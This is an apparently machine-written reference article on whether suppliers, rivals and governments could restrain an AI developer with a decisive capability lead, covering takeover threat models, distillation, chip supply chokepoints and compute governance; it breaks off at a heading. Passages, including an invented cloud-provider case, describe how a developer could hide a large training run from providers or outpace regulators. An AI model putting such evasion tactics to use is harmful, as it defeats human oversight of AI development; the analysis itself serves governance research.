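# External constraints on an AI developer with a decisive capability lead

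## What a decisive lead is and when an outside constraint binds

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability reached so far. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are examples. When the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote *Could a company overpower nations*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the three had stayed within a few months of each other in capability for about two years.

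Other parties limit what an AI developer can do. Rivals can take its customers, chip makers can refuse to sell to it, courts can fine it, and its own government can seize its property. These limits work because the developer needs things that others control, and because nobody yet depends on it so heavily that they are afraid to oppose it. Both conditions could change if one developer's systems pulled far ahead of everyone else's. As far as outsiders can tell, no company has such a lead today, so writing about it relies mostly on history, economics and thought experiments.

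### Lag and capability gap

A lead has two measures. The lag is the calendar time a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. The capability gap is the difference between what the leader's and the follower's systems can do at the same moment.

The same lag in time can mean very different gaps in capability. A rough measure of capability is the longest job that an AI system can finish unaided. If that length doubles every six months and the follower trails by six months, the leader's system can finish a two-day job when the follower's can finish a one-day job. If it doubles every month, the same lag means the leader's system can finish a 64-day job. In general, with a lag of L and a doubling time of d, the leader's jobs are 2^(L/d) times as long.

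Once AI systems do most of the work of designing and testing better AI systems (automated AI research), progress per month could rise steeply. This worries Cotra because she thinks there is a good chance that a company only a few months ahead at that point would soon have systems vastly more powerful than any competitor's.

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) makes an older, quantitative version of the argument. It uses the Elo scale from chess, on which a 400-point advantage means winning about 90 per cent of the time. Kokotajlo claimed that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest state had an advantage of at least 400 points over the entire world of thirty years earlier. His example was Germany in 1939 against the whole world of about 1910. If AI drives change 10 to 100 times faster than the Industrial Revolution did, a lead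 of between about four months and three years would give the same advantage. Kokotajlo put the chance that a single AI project could then take over the world, if it chose to, at 30 per cent or more.

He acknowledged that this was an argument by analogy, and one step in it seems imprecise. He equated a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of Industrial Revolution progress, but his multipliers give 5 to 50 years, and only the upper part of that range reaches his thirty-year mark.

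Outsiders may also misjudge the size of the lead. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, whether or not anyone else can use it. Cotra points out that a leader could deploy its most advanced system only internally and not sell it to anyone, including the government. Rivals and officials who compared only released models would then underestimate the leader's advantage.

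### Decisive strategic advantage

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme case of a lead a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". An actor could have such an advantage and never use it.

This is a very demanding standard. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that being much more powerful than an opponent is not enough to meet it. The United States outmatched its enemies in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and by his account failed in all three. He also cites North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose inhabitants have driven off visitors with stone-age weapons. The island is a weak example, as he partly concedes, because no industrial state has much to gain by subduing it. The wars are better evidence, though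 the United States limited the harm it was willing to do in them.

Mateusz applies the term to states, asking whether the United States could gain such an advantage over China. Other authors use it more widely. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) applies it to whichever actor controls the AI, including companies. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain.) *AGI and World Government*, from the research organisation Forethought, suggests that a large enough burst of self-improvement could effectively give the first project to build AGI a decisive strategic advantage "unless quickly checked by other actors".

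A company would find that proviso much harder to escape than a state would, because it has no territory or army and is subject to a state's law. It also starts with far fewer resources. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, the richest country earns no more than a quarter of world output, while no company earns even 1 per cent. In her 2014 reading-group thread *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace thought it plausible that the United States could have dominated the world with its first atom bombs, but noted that any small group inside the country would have found it hard to do the same. In the same thread, the AI researcher Paul Christiano judged that other people would be more likely to confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets than to let the firm seize theirs, unless a rapid jump in capability took the world by surprise.

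Some sceptics go further and argue that a single project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answers with a toy model in which each project makes discoveries at its own rate and either publishes them or keeps them secret. Every project can use everything published, so the project with the most secret discoveries is ahead of each of the others, even though together they discover far more than it does. If it also makes discoveries slightly faster than the runner-up, its lead grows. The model assumes that projects can keep their discoveries secret, and Kokotajlo acknowledges that he is not confident about how AI will affect leaks and spying.

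A company can escape a particular constraint without dominating the world. For example, it could outgrow its dependence on one supplier while remaining fully subject to its own government's power.

### How far ahead is far enough

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum number the levels of AI capability, starting with CL-1 for the present frontier. A level that gives a decisive advantage over today's AI might not give one over AI one level behind. For example, a developer at CL-30 might overwhelm a rival at CL-15 without any single step between those levels being decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest, however, that people who urge their country to race seem to imagine some level CL-N that gives its owner a decisive advantage over everyone with weaker AI, including a rival at CL-(N-1).

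Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw on Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied how earlier general-purpose technologies spread and doubt that AI will quickly lead to military dominance. On that view, armies still need large numbers of drones and other weapons, and slow progress in robotics holds back the factories that would make them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a trailing state might prevent a wide gap by stealing the leader's model or sabotaging its data centres, but they call none of these arguments conclusive.

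Many people in the field believe the opposite. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) survey expert statements and call this position the dominance doctrine. Its adherents expect that once AI systems do the research, the quality of the best available system will set the pace of progress. Because the leader has the best system, they expect even a small initial lead to grow until it is insurmountable. Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, who wrote in *The free world must prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". He made this conditional on a rapid "intelligence explosion" in which AI improves AI, so that those months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones.

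Aschenbrenner's historical comparison is the 1991 Gulf War, which he reads as a contest between armies 20 to 30 years apart in technology. The American-led coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. The war killed 292 coalition troops and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

That is a case of CL-30 against CL-15. Aschenbrenner and his critics can therefore agree that a decisive advantage takes a very large capability gap, but they disagree about how few months of lag could produce such a gap. The coalition had also spent those decades building and fielding its stealth aircraft and guided bombs, whereas a company a few months ahead would have designs but not yet weapons. Aschenbrenner replies that superhuman hacking alone might shut down an opponent's forces before any factory had to build anything. If he is right about hacking, the argument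 that a capability lead converts slowly into military power is much weaker.

A small lead grows in relative terms only if the more capable system also improves at a faster rate. In the example of the doubling jobs, if leader and follower both double every month, the leader's jobs stay 64 times as long as the follower's. The leader could improve faster, since a better AI researcher may find improvements sooner, but it might not if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Nobody has yet settled which effect would be stronger.

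Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's other answer to the intelligence explosion argument is that a decisive strategic advantage requires somebody to stay in control of the leading systems, and very fast, incautious progress makes that less likely. This gives a company good reason not to want an explosion, but it should not reassure outsiders, because a supplier or a court would hardly find it easier to restrain a system that its own developer no longer controlled.

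### A test for outside constraints

An external constraint is anything outside the company that can stop it, slow it or make it change course against its wishes. Boards, staff and company policies are internal constraints, and the people in charge can often replace or rewrite them. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) makes the same distinction, listing stronger corporate governance separately from a government-defined framework.

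The test that follows is this reference's own device and has no standing in the literature. An external constraint binds a company if all five of these conditions hold:

1. The holder of the constraint can see what the company is doing.
2. The holder has the means to hurt the company or deny it something.
3. The holder has reason to use those means.
4. The company has no easy substitute for what the holder would withhold.
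5. The holder's time to constrain is shorter than the company's time to independence.

The time to constrain is how long the holder needs to notice a problem, decide to act and affect the company. The time to independence is how long it takes before the holder can no longer do the company significant harm. Both start when the company begins whatever the holder would want to stop.

*On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* describes a concept similar to the time condition, in which an actor reaches "escape velocity" if it passes a self-sustaining level of power before the actors it threatens can recognise the danger, coordinate and respond. That concept treats everyone else as one potential coalition, whereas the five conditions apply to one holder at a time, because a company may be free of its suppliers and still answer to its government, or the reverse.

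A large capability lead would mainly make the time condition harder to meet. Automated AI research could shorten the company's time to independence from years to months, while legislators and judges kept working at their usual speed. A lead could also make it harder for overseers to see what the company is doing. Cotra expects that people will increasingly need AI to monitor AI, as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. If only the company's own systems were good enough, overseers would have to rely on the company they were supposed to check.

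### An invented case: the cloud provider

Suppose a developer rents chips from a cloud provider for a 120-day training run, and the provider would want to stop the run if it knew how powerful the model would be. On day 20 the provider's engineers notice that the run is far larger than the developer had declared. Managers take ten days to decide to stop it, and the engineers take two more to cut off access, so the time to constrain is 32 days. No other provider has enough idle chips and the developer's own data centre is years away, so the time to independence is 120 days, when the run ends and the developer can copy the finished model elsewhere. The provider stops the run when about a quarter of it is done.

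In this example, changing either of two facts would remove the constraint. If the developer had spread the work over a dozen accounts in its subsidiaries' names, the engineers would have seen only ordinary jobs, and the managers would have had nothing to decide. If the provider had owned the chips but kept them in the developer's building, where only the developer's staff could switch them off, it would have known about the work but had no means of acting on what it knew.

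If this customer brought in half of the provider's revenue, the managers might let the run finish to keep that revenue, and a developer that expected this could ignore their warnings. A second provider with idle chips would be an easy substitute. The developer would move its half-trained model there, lose perhaps a week, and carry on.

For the time condition, suppose that the developer's internal AI systems find a training method that takes a quarter of the time, so the run ends on day 30. The provider has the same engineers, contract and motives as before, and it cuts off access on day 32, two days after the developer has copied the finished model elsewhere. The provider may still control the chips the developer planned to use to run the model for customers. That would be a separate constraint, on use rather than training, and its timing would have to be assessed separately.

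## How long a lead lasts against rival developers

A rival developer can restrain a leader without meaning to, just by building models for its own profit. The cloud provider in the last example, by contrast, had to notice a problem and decide to act. Once the rival's models are about as good as the leader's, customers, investors and governments can turn to the rival instead. The time to constrain is therefore roughly the lag, or how long the rival takes to match the leader's models.

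### How followers catch up

A follower can make the leader's discoveries for itself. Its researchers work on the same problems with much the same tools, and a company short of compute has a strong motive to find methods that use less. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. But it notes that many of the most notable advances, including reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google, which had far more compute. Researchers often need large experiments to learn whether an idea works at scale.

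A capability is easier to develop once someone has shown that it is possible. OpenAI's o1 was the first reasoning model, a model trained to work through intermediate steps before answering. Several other developers released their own within months, some using several times less training compute. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, despite having little public information about it.

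Followers learn a leader's methods directly from published research and by hiring its researchers. Papers describe what worked, and researchers who change employer also know what failed, which rarely appears in print. But leaders also learn from their followers' papers, and they can usually offer researchers higher pay. According to Epoch AI, early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that they have to do most of the work themselves despite what they learn from others. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

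A rival can catch up much faster by stealing a model than by developing one. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the whole model, though they still need the chips to run it. Stealing training methods or code is less valuable because the thief must still do the training. Neither kind of theft keeps a follower level for long if the leader's next model is only months away and the follower lacks the staff and compute to build its own. The exception would be a stolen model good enough to do AI research, since the thief could use it to help develop a successor.

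A follower can also spend more to catch up, provided somebody will sell it chips. This is easiest for a rich company that has fallen slightly behind, such as Google at various times, and hardest for the small developers that Epoch AI calls compute-poor. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI doubts that copying and clever methods can make up for a tenfold disadvantage, though it says the evidence is thin.

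### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A rival can also distill another developer's model by sending it many questions and training its own model on the answers. The most valuable outputs are reasoning traces, the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer, and developers try to hide them.

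Distillation, or training a model on a rival's outputs, has grown quickly if the companies reporting it are right. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of holding over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By October, Anthropic was accusing seven. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. Alibaba's operators allegedly made Claude show its reasoning by adding a fixed instruction to every request, then used the results to train Alibaba's Qwen models.

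Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, made a similar accusation in September. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy and says it makes their development significantly faster and cheaper. Anthropic and the agencies both have an interest in presenting Chinese progress as copied. Moonshot, one of the companies they named, has denied building its models this way.

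Public experiments suggest a smaller effect. In a comparison by Epoch AI, DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5 per cent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Among the smaller models trained on R1's outputs, the largest scored 62.1 per cent and the smallest 33.8 per cent. From this and other cases, Epoch AI guesses that such distillation can cut the compute a follower needs by a factor of several, but probably less than ten. Distilled models may also do well on the tests their makers had in mind but worse on other tasks. And training on the leader's answers probably cannot replace the large-scale trial-and-error training needed to build a strong reasoning model.

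Leading developers have begun to limit how much rivals can gain by distilling their models. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports Anthropic's claim that new safeguards cut the data harvested from Claude by about 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal test in which simulated attackers recovered hidden reasoning 54 per cent of the time from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 per cent of the time from its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. No outsider has confirmed either result.

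Rivals blocked from distilling one model may switch to another. According to Infobae, Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Fable, Anthropic's best-defended model, and turned to the older Opus 4.6. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* relays an unverified report that DeepSeek and Moonshot switched to OpenAI's model after Anthropic tightened its defences. Switching works while several companies have models of similar quality. If one company were far ahead, its rivals could still distil the second-best model, but they would gain little of what only the best model could do.

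### When the leader keeps its best model to itself

A company can completely prevent distillation of a model by never letting outsiders use it. Using the model only internally also hides that something new is possible, so rivals have less reason to work on the right problem. They also cannot reconstruct a method from a product they have never seen.

The other channels stay at least partly open. Staff who know how the model works can still leave, and somebody might still break into the servers that hold its weights. Theft would become more attractive because a rival could no longer pay for the model's outputs. The company would have to decide separately to stop publishing its methods. Nothing it did with its own model would stop rivals from making the same discoveries independently or raising more money.

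Withholding a model also costs revenue, although it frees the chips that would have served customers. A company could compromise by selling a weaker model and using the stronger one for research, so that rivals could distil only the weaker one.

### What the measurements show

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place on it for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that, by Epoch AI's count, the lead had changed hands 17 times by June 2026 and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. The longest lead after GPT-4's was o1's, at just over three months.

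Seven weeks is a rough guide to how long a company leads, partly because a company keeps its lead when its new model replaces its own old one. The scores are also imprecise, so some changes of leader may be noise. In a table that Epoch AI published in May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, with an error range of 155.4 to 165.8, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 156.2, with a range of 153.1 to 164.1.

The lead was still moving between companies late in 2026. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a different measure, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* found in April that several large businesses were avoiding long commitments to any one model so that they could switch. In practice, competition restrains a leader through customers'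 ability to switch, which works only while the alternatives are good enough.

Researchers have measured the lag most often for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They usually take an open-weight model's score and find when a closed model first reached it. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index designed for comparisons over time. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking. Barry also looked only at hacking in a later analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

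| Published | Estimate by | Follower | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Leading open-weight models | General | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Leading open-weight models since January 2026 | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight leader | General | 93 days |
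| December 2026 | Raschka | Amazon Ergo, the American open-weight leader | General | 177 days |

These figures do not form a single trend, because the tests and models differ. A model's lag also depends on the date it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when the Chinese company Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. It was 93 days behind on 3 December only because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model appearing.

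AISI's study is the most detailed of these. It gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks, some within reach of a technically minded novice and others requiring an expert. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks. One of these takes 32 steps to break into fully, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far on that network as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks. The lag was six to ten months in its earlier tests of models released between January and September 2025.

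A leader could lose its advantage on general tests but keep its advantage in hacking, which matters most to a government. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on some important benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin when AISI and its American counterpart tested it on offensive hacking.

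These lags are all measured between public releases. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a leader used a model internally for three months before releasing it, and a follower released its models as soon as they were ready, a measured lag of three months would correspond to a real lag of six.

### Whether more compute buys a lasting lead

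In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Abiri (2025) uses the shrinking gap between American and Chinese models to argue that leads in AI do not last. He is criticising the idea that a country should drop safety rules to stay ahead. The United States has about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China, and in 2024 it attracted $109 billion in private AI investment against China's $9.3 billion. Even so, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year.

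Abiri's main explanation is falling costs. Training a model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later. Rivals can therefore match the leader's earlier models much more cheaply, but the leader can use the same savings to move further ahead. Test scores can also exaggerate convergence, because two models that answer nearly every question correctly will look equal even if one is much better at harder work.

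Epoch AI's index supports a weaker version of his claim. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models lagged by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. America's extra compute seems to have given it a lead of some months that lasted without becoming overwhelming. Any single American company gained less of an advantage, because its American rivals had plenty of compute too.

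The best reply to Abiri is that his record comes from a period when people did most of the research. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought that AI was giving its developers gains that were perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. A company with more compute could then run more copies of a better AI researcher, and its advantage might grow even if its share of the world's chips did not.

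### The same lag with a larger gap

The frontier on the index has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, compared with about 8 before, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a three-month lag is a gap of about 3.75 points, almost exactly the difference between GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and GPT-5.2, which followed in December.

Now suppose the leader reaches a level at which automated AI research makes it five times faster, so that it gains 75 points a year. The follower carries on at 15 points a year and gets to the same level three months later. It then speeds up fivefold as well. By that time the leader has gained another 18.75 points, and the two move on at equal speed:

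- before the speed-up: 15 × 3/12 = 3.75 points
- after both have sped up: 75 × 3/12 = 18.75 points

The lag stays at three months, but the capability gap becomes five times as large. On Epoch AI's scale, the larger gap is about the distance between GPT-4.1 (April 2025) and Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026). The leader would therefore have an advantage equal to about a year of progress at the old pace, but an outsider who looked only at the lag would see no change.

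An outsider who looked only at the gap could overestimate how long a lead will last. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes a backward-looking lag (how long ago the leader was where the follower is now) from a forward-looking one (how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level). In its example, the follower is 18.75 points behind just before it speeds up. It would have needed 15 months to reach the leader's current level at its old rate, but it takes three months because it speeds up.

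The arithmetic treats progress as smooth, but new models arrive in jumps, so the first closed model to pass a follower's score may have passed it by a wide margin. At 15 points a year, a four-month lag should mean a gap of 5 points, yet Epoch AI measured an average gap of 8 for open-weight models. A point near the top of the index also may not represent the same amount of useful ability as one lower down.

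The assumption that the follower speeds up as much as the leader matters more. If the follower had fewer chips and managed only a threefold speed-up, it would gain 45 points a year while the leader gained 75. Six months later the gap would be 33.75 points and the lag would have grown to 5.4 months. If the follower stole the leader's AI researcher on the first day, and had the compute to use it, the gap would hardly widen.

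### Whether research could become five times faster

Laboratories report that their own models do a growing share of their research, but this does not mean that the research is speeding up nearly as much. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling of pace, which would still be far less than a fivefold increase.

Both reports can be true. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the job would take three quarters as long, so research would go only a third faster. Doubling the pace would require cutting the time by half, and a fivefold speed-up would require cutting it by 80 per cent. This assumes that the laboratory does the same research as before. The gain could be larger if AI also thought of better experiments, or tried ideas that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

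The public index shows no such jump up to spring 2026. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI's score rose by 8.2 points, or about 12 points a year. The earlier acceleration, from 8 to 15 points a year, roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, and Epoch AI links it to those models and to more training by trial and error. These figures don't rule out a fivefold speed-up later, but it would be a break with the record so far.

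The need to run experiments may limit how much AI researchers could speed up research. Epoch AI finds that most of the compute AI laboratories buy goes on experiments, and even a million AI researchers would have to wait for the results. In a simple model, research speed is proportional to √(L × K), where L is the amount of research labour and K is the compute for experiments. The square root is only illustrative, but it means that if K stays fixed, a fivefold speed-up takes 25 times as much labour. AI researchers might need less compute for experiments if they chose them well or wrote more efficient code, but they would also take up chips that could otherwise run experiments.

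Diminishing returns can also keep AI research from accelerating. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and doubling their ability doubles the speed at which they work. Progress then accelerates only if each doubling of ability requires less than twice as much research as the last. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one requires one and a half times as much research as the one before, the second takes four and a half months and the third less than three and a half. If each requires three times as much, the second takes nine months and the third more than thirteen.

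Scarce compute makes that condition harder to meet. Under the square-root rule, doubling the AI researchers' ability makes research only about 1.4 times faster, so the loop accelerates only if each step is less than about 1.4 times as hard as the last. If each step were 1.5 times as hard, the loop would speed up with unlimited compute but slow down with scarce compute. Buying more chips could make it speed up again, so the leader's suppliers have some influence over how long a burst of progress lasts.

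A burst that ended would give the leader a temporary advantage. In the earlier example, suppose the leader's fivefold speed-up lasts six months and the follower's identical speed-up starts three months later. The gap reaches 18.75 points after three months, stays there until the leader slows down at six months, and falls back to 3.75 points by the ninth month. If the leader meant to use its advantage to become independent of its suppliers or its government, it would have the full gap for only about three months.

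## Suppliers of chips, cloud capacity and power

A company with a temporary lead would depend on other companies to make, house and power the equipment it needs to exploit that lead. Compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, reaches a developer through a long chain of suppliers. Some stages are chokepoints, with so few suppliers that one of them can block everyone downstream. A supplier could refuse to sell, delay or ration deliveries, raise prices, or monitor what the customer does.

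### From lithography to electricity

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes the supply chain from the machines that print circuits onto silicon to the data centres where the finished chips run. Its market share figures mostly date from 2020 to 2023, so they are a better guide to the chain's general structure than to its exact current state.

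The most advanced chips depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines for it. The machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a competitor could not appear quickly, although some analysts think other equipment could produce high-end chips less efficiently. ASML could refuse to sell more machines, but its customers are chip factories, which would keep using the machines they have. An AI developer would notice only when the factories failed to expand, probably years later, and its rivals would suffer just as much.

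Taiwan's TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. In 2020 it had about 90 per cent of the market for making other companies' advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest. In autumn 2026, Anthropic said in its IPO prospectus that most of the capacity to make these chips was still in Taiwan. It also warned that efforts to build factories elsewhere were at an early stage, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. TSMC could reject a chip design or move it down the queue, and the customer would feel the effect some months later, once the chips already in production had run out.

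Advanced AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep them from sitting idle. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) notes that this memory often makes up nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make almost all of it. If they rationed it, chip deliveries would slow within months, even if TSMC had spare capacity. But they sell to chip companies, so they could not easily single out one AI developer.

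Nvidia, which designs chips and pays others to make them, had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPUs in the early 2020s. Most developers use this type of chip for AI, but they now have more alternatives to Nvidia, including Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and AMD's GPUs. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026) reported a large AMD order in July. Buyers measure such orders by the electricity the chips will use, and one gigawatt would supply about 700,000 American homes. A chip designer knows its large customers and can choose to fill one customer's orders last. This would affect the customer from its next delivery, but the customer would keep the chips it already had.

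Most AI development runs on chips rented from cloud providers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own most of the data centres outside China that can train large models, though smaller specialist providers, called neoclouds, have grown since Sastry and colleagues published their paper. A cloud provider can cut off a customer within minutes. It can also see how many chips the customer is using and for how long, but not necessarily what it is using them for.

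Electricity usually comes through a single local network, whose operator can delay a new data centre for years. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) describes how data centres helped to exhaust the grid in West London, where some housing developers were told in 2022 that they might wait until 2037 for a connection. In Ireland, data centres used 22 per cent of all electricity in 2024, and new ones must now provide generation or storage to match their maximum demand. Cutting power to an existing site would shut it down as soon as its backup supply ran out, but would affect only that site.

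The suppliers that are hardest to replace are among the slowest to affect an AI developer, and they can rarely target one company. Cloud providers are easier to replace when the market has spare capacity, but they can act immediately against a single customer.

### Why compute is easier to control than other inputs

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or skilled researchers. The first is that large amounts of compute are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which Amazon announced in 2023, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting storage and cooling. Buildings on this scale need permits and power connections, and most are easy to find on satellite images. However, the images don't show what the computers inside are doing, and most large data centres also do work unrelated to AI.

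Compute is also excludable, because whoever physically holds a chip can keep others from using it. But anyone can copy an algorithm once it is published. The American government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

Computing power is also quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and measure each chip's operations per second, memory and speed of data exchange with other chips. No comparable measure exists for a research team's talent.

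Finally, the supply chain is concentrated, so anyone who wants to track or restrict advanced chips has only a few companies to deal with.

These properties were meant mainly to interest governments, and they help a private supplier less. A chip designer can withhold chips from a customer before delivery, but afterwards whoever runs the data centre controls who can use them.

### What has strained the four properties

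A training run is easiest to detect when it takes place in one large building. Developers have started to spread runs over several sites, mainly because enough power is hard to find in one place. OpenAI did this with GPT-4.5 and Google with Gemini 1.5. Each site trains its own copy of the model on part of the data, and the sites regularly combine what their copies have learned.

Combining the copies used to require extremely fast connections. Newer methods often need up to 500 times less communication, according to Kryś and colleagues. When the start-up Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-1 model on chips on different continents, the sites synchronised only once every 38 minutes, over ordinary internet connections.

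Instead of using many accounts with one cloud provider, a developer could hide a large run by dividing it among several providers, each of which would see only a modest job. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring. Providers might detect it by monitoring how much data each group of chips exchanges and with which addresses, but they would probably have to share that information with one another, even though they are competitors.

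Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, where one organisation coordinates many sites, from decentralised training, where volunteers or small firms contribute chips without anyone in charge. Decentralised training could be harder to shut down, because a network with no central server can keep running after losing some of its members. No project had fully decentralised its training by mid-2025, and the models trained by such methods, at about 10 billion parameters, did worse on tests than others of similar size. A leading developer would gain more from distributed training, which would reduce its dependence on any one site while keeping the model under its control.

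None of these methods greatly reduces the total number of chips a developer needs. Better algorithms do, and they also make it harder to judge what a given number of chips can achieve. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, reports that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability halves about every eight months. At that rate, training a model of the same capability a year later would take just over a third as much compute, so an estimate of a company's capability based on last year's relationship between chips and capability would be too low.

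Egan also describes developments that weaken the other two properties. Smugglers have brought chips into China despite American export controls, so exclusion is imperfect. China is also investing close to $100 billion through a state fund to build its own chip industry, which could eventually give buyers a supply chain outside American control. An American developer could hardly switch to that supply chain without the US government noticing, so for now it matters more to the leader's Chinese rivals.

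### The stock of chips and the flow of new ones

Suppliers upstream of the data centre control the flow of new chips to the developer, but they have little control over the chips already running for it.

Suppose a leader has twice as much compute as its nearest rival, and both double their compute every year. If suppliers stop all deliveries to the leader, its compute stops growing and the rival catches up in twelve months. In general, a rival that doubles its compute every T months needs T × log₂(r) months to catch up with a leader that has r times as much. With yearly doubling, a leader with four times as much compute could go two years without a new chip before its rival caught up.

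Now suppose deliveries continue, but a cloud provider that runs half of the leader's workload cuts the leader off. The leader falls from 2 units to 1 on the first day, level with the rival.

| What happens | Leader on day 1 | Leader after 3 months | Leader after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Deliveries stop | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A cloud provider removes half | 1 | 1.2 | 2 |

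The rival has 1.2 units of compute after three months and 2 after twelve. Either action therefore leaves the leader and the rival with equal compute after a year, but three months into an embargo on new chips, the leader would still have about 1.7 times as much. If the leader needed only those three months to exploit a burst of automated AI research, the embargo would take effect too late to stop it.

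If the leader lost half its compute, the effect on its research speed would depend on how much of the research was automated. Under the square-root rule from the previous section, research slows by about 29 per cent if people do the work and only the compute for experiments falls by half. If AI systems do the research on the same chips, research labour also falls by half, and research runs at half speed. A leader that relied more on automated researchers would therefore be more vulnerable to its cloud providers, unless it could move other work, such as serving customers, off its remaining chips.

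### Whether suppliers would act on their own

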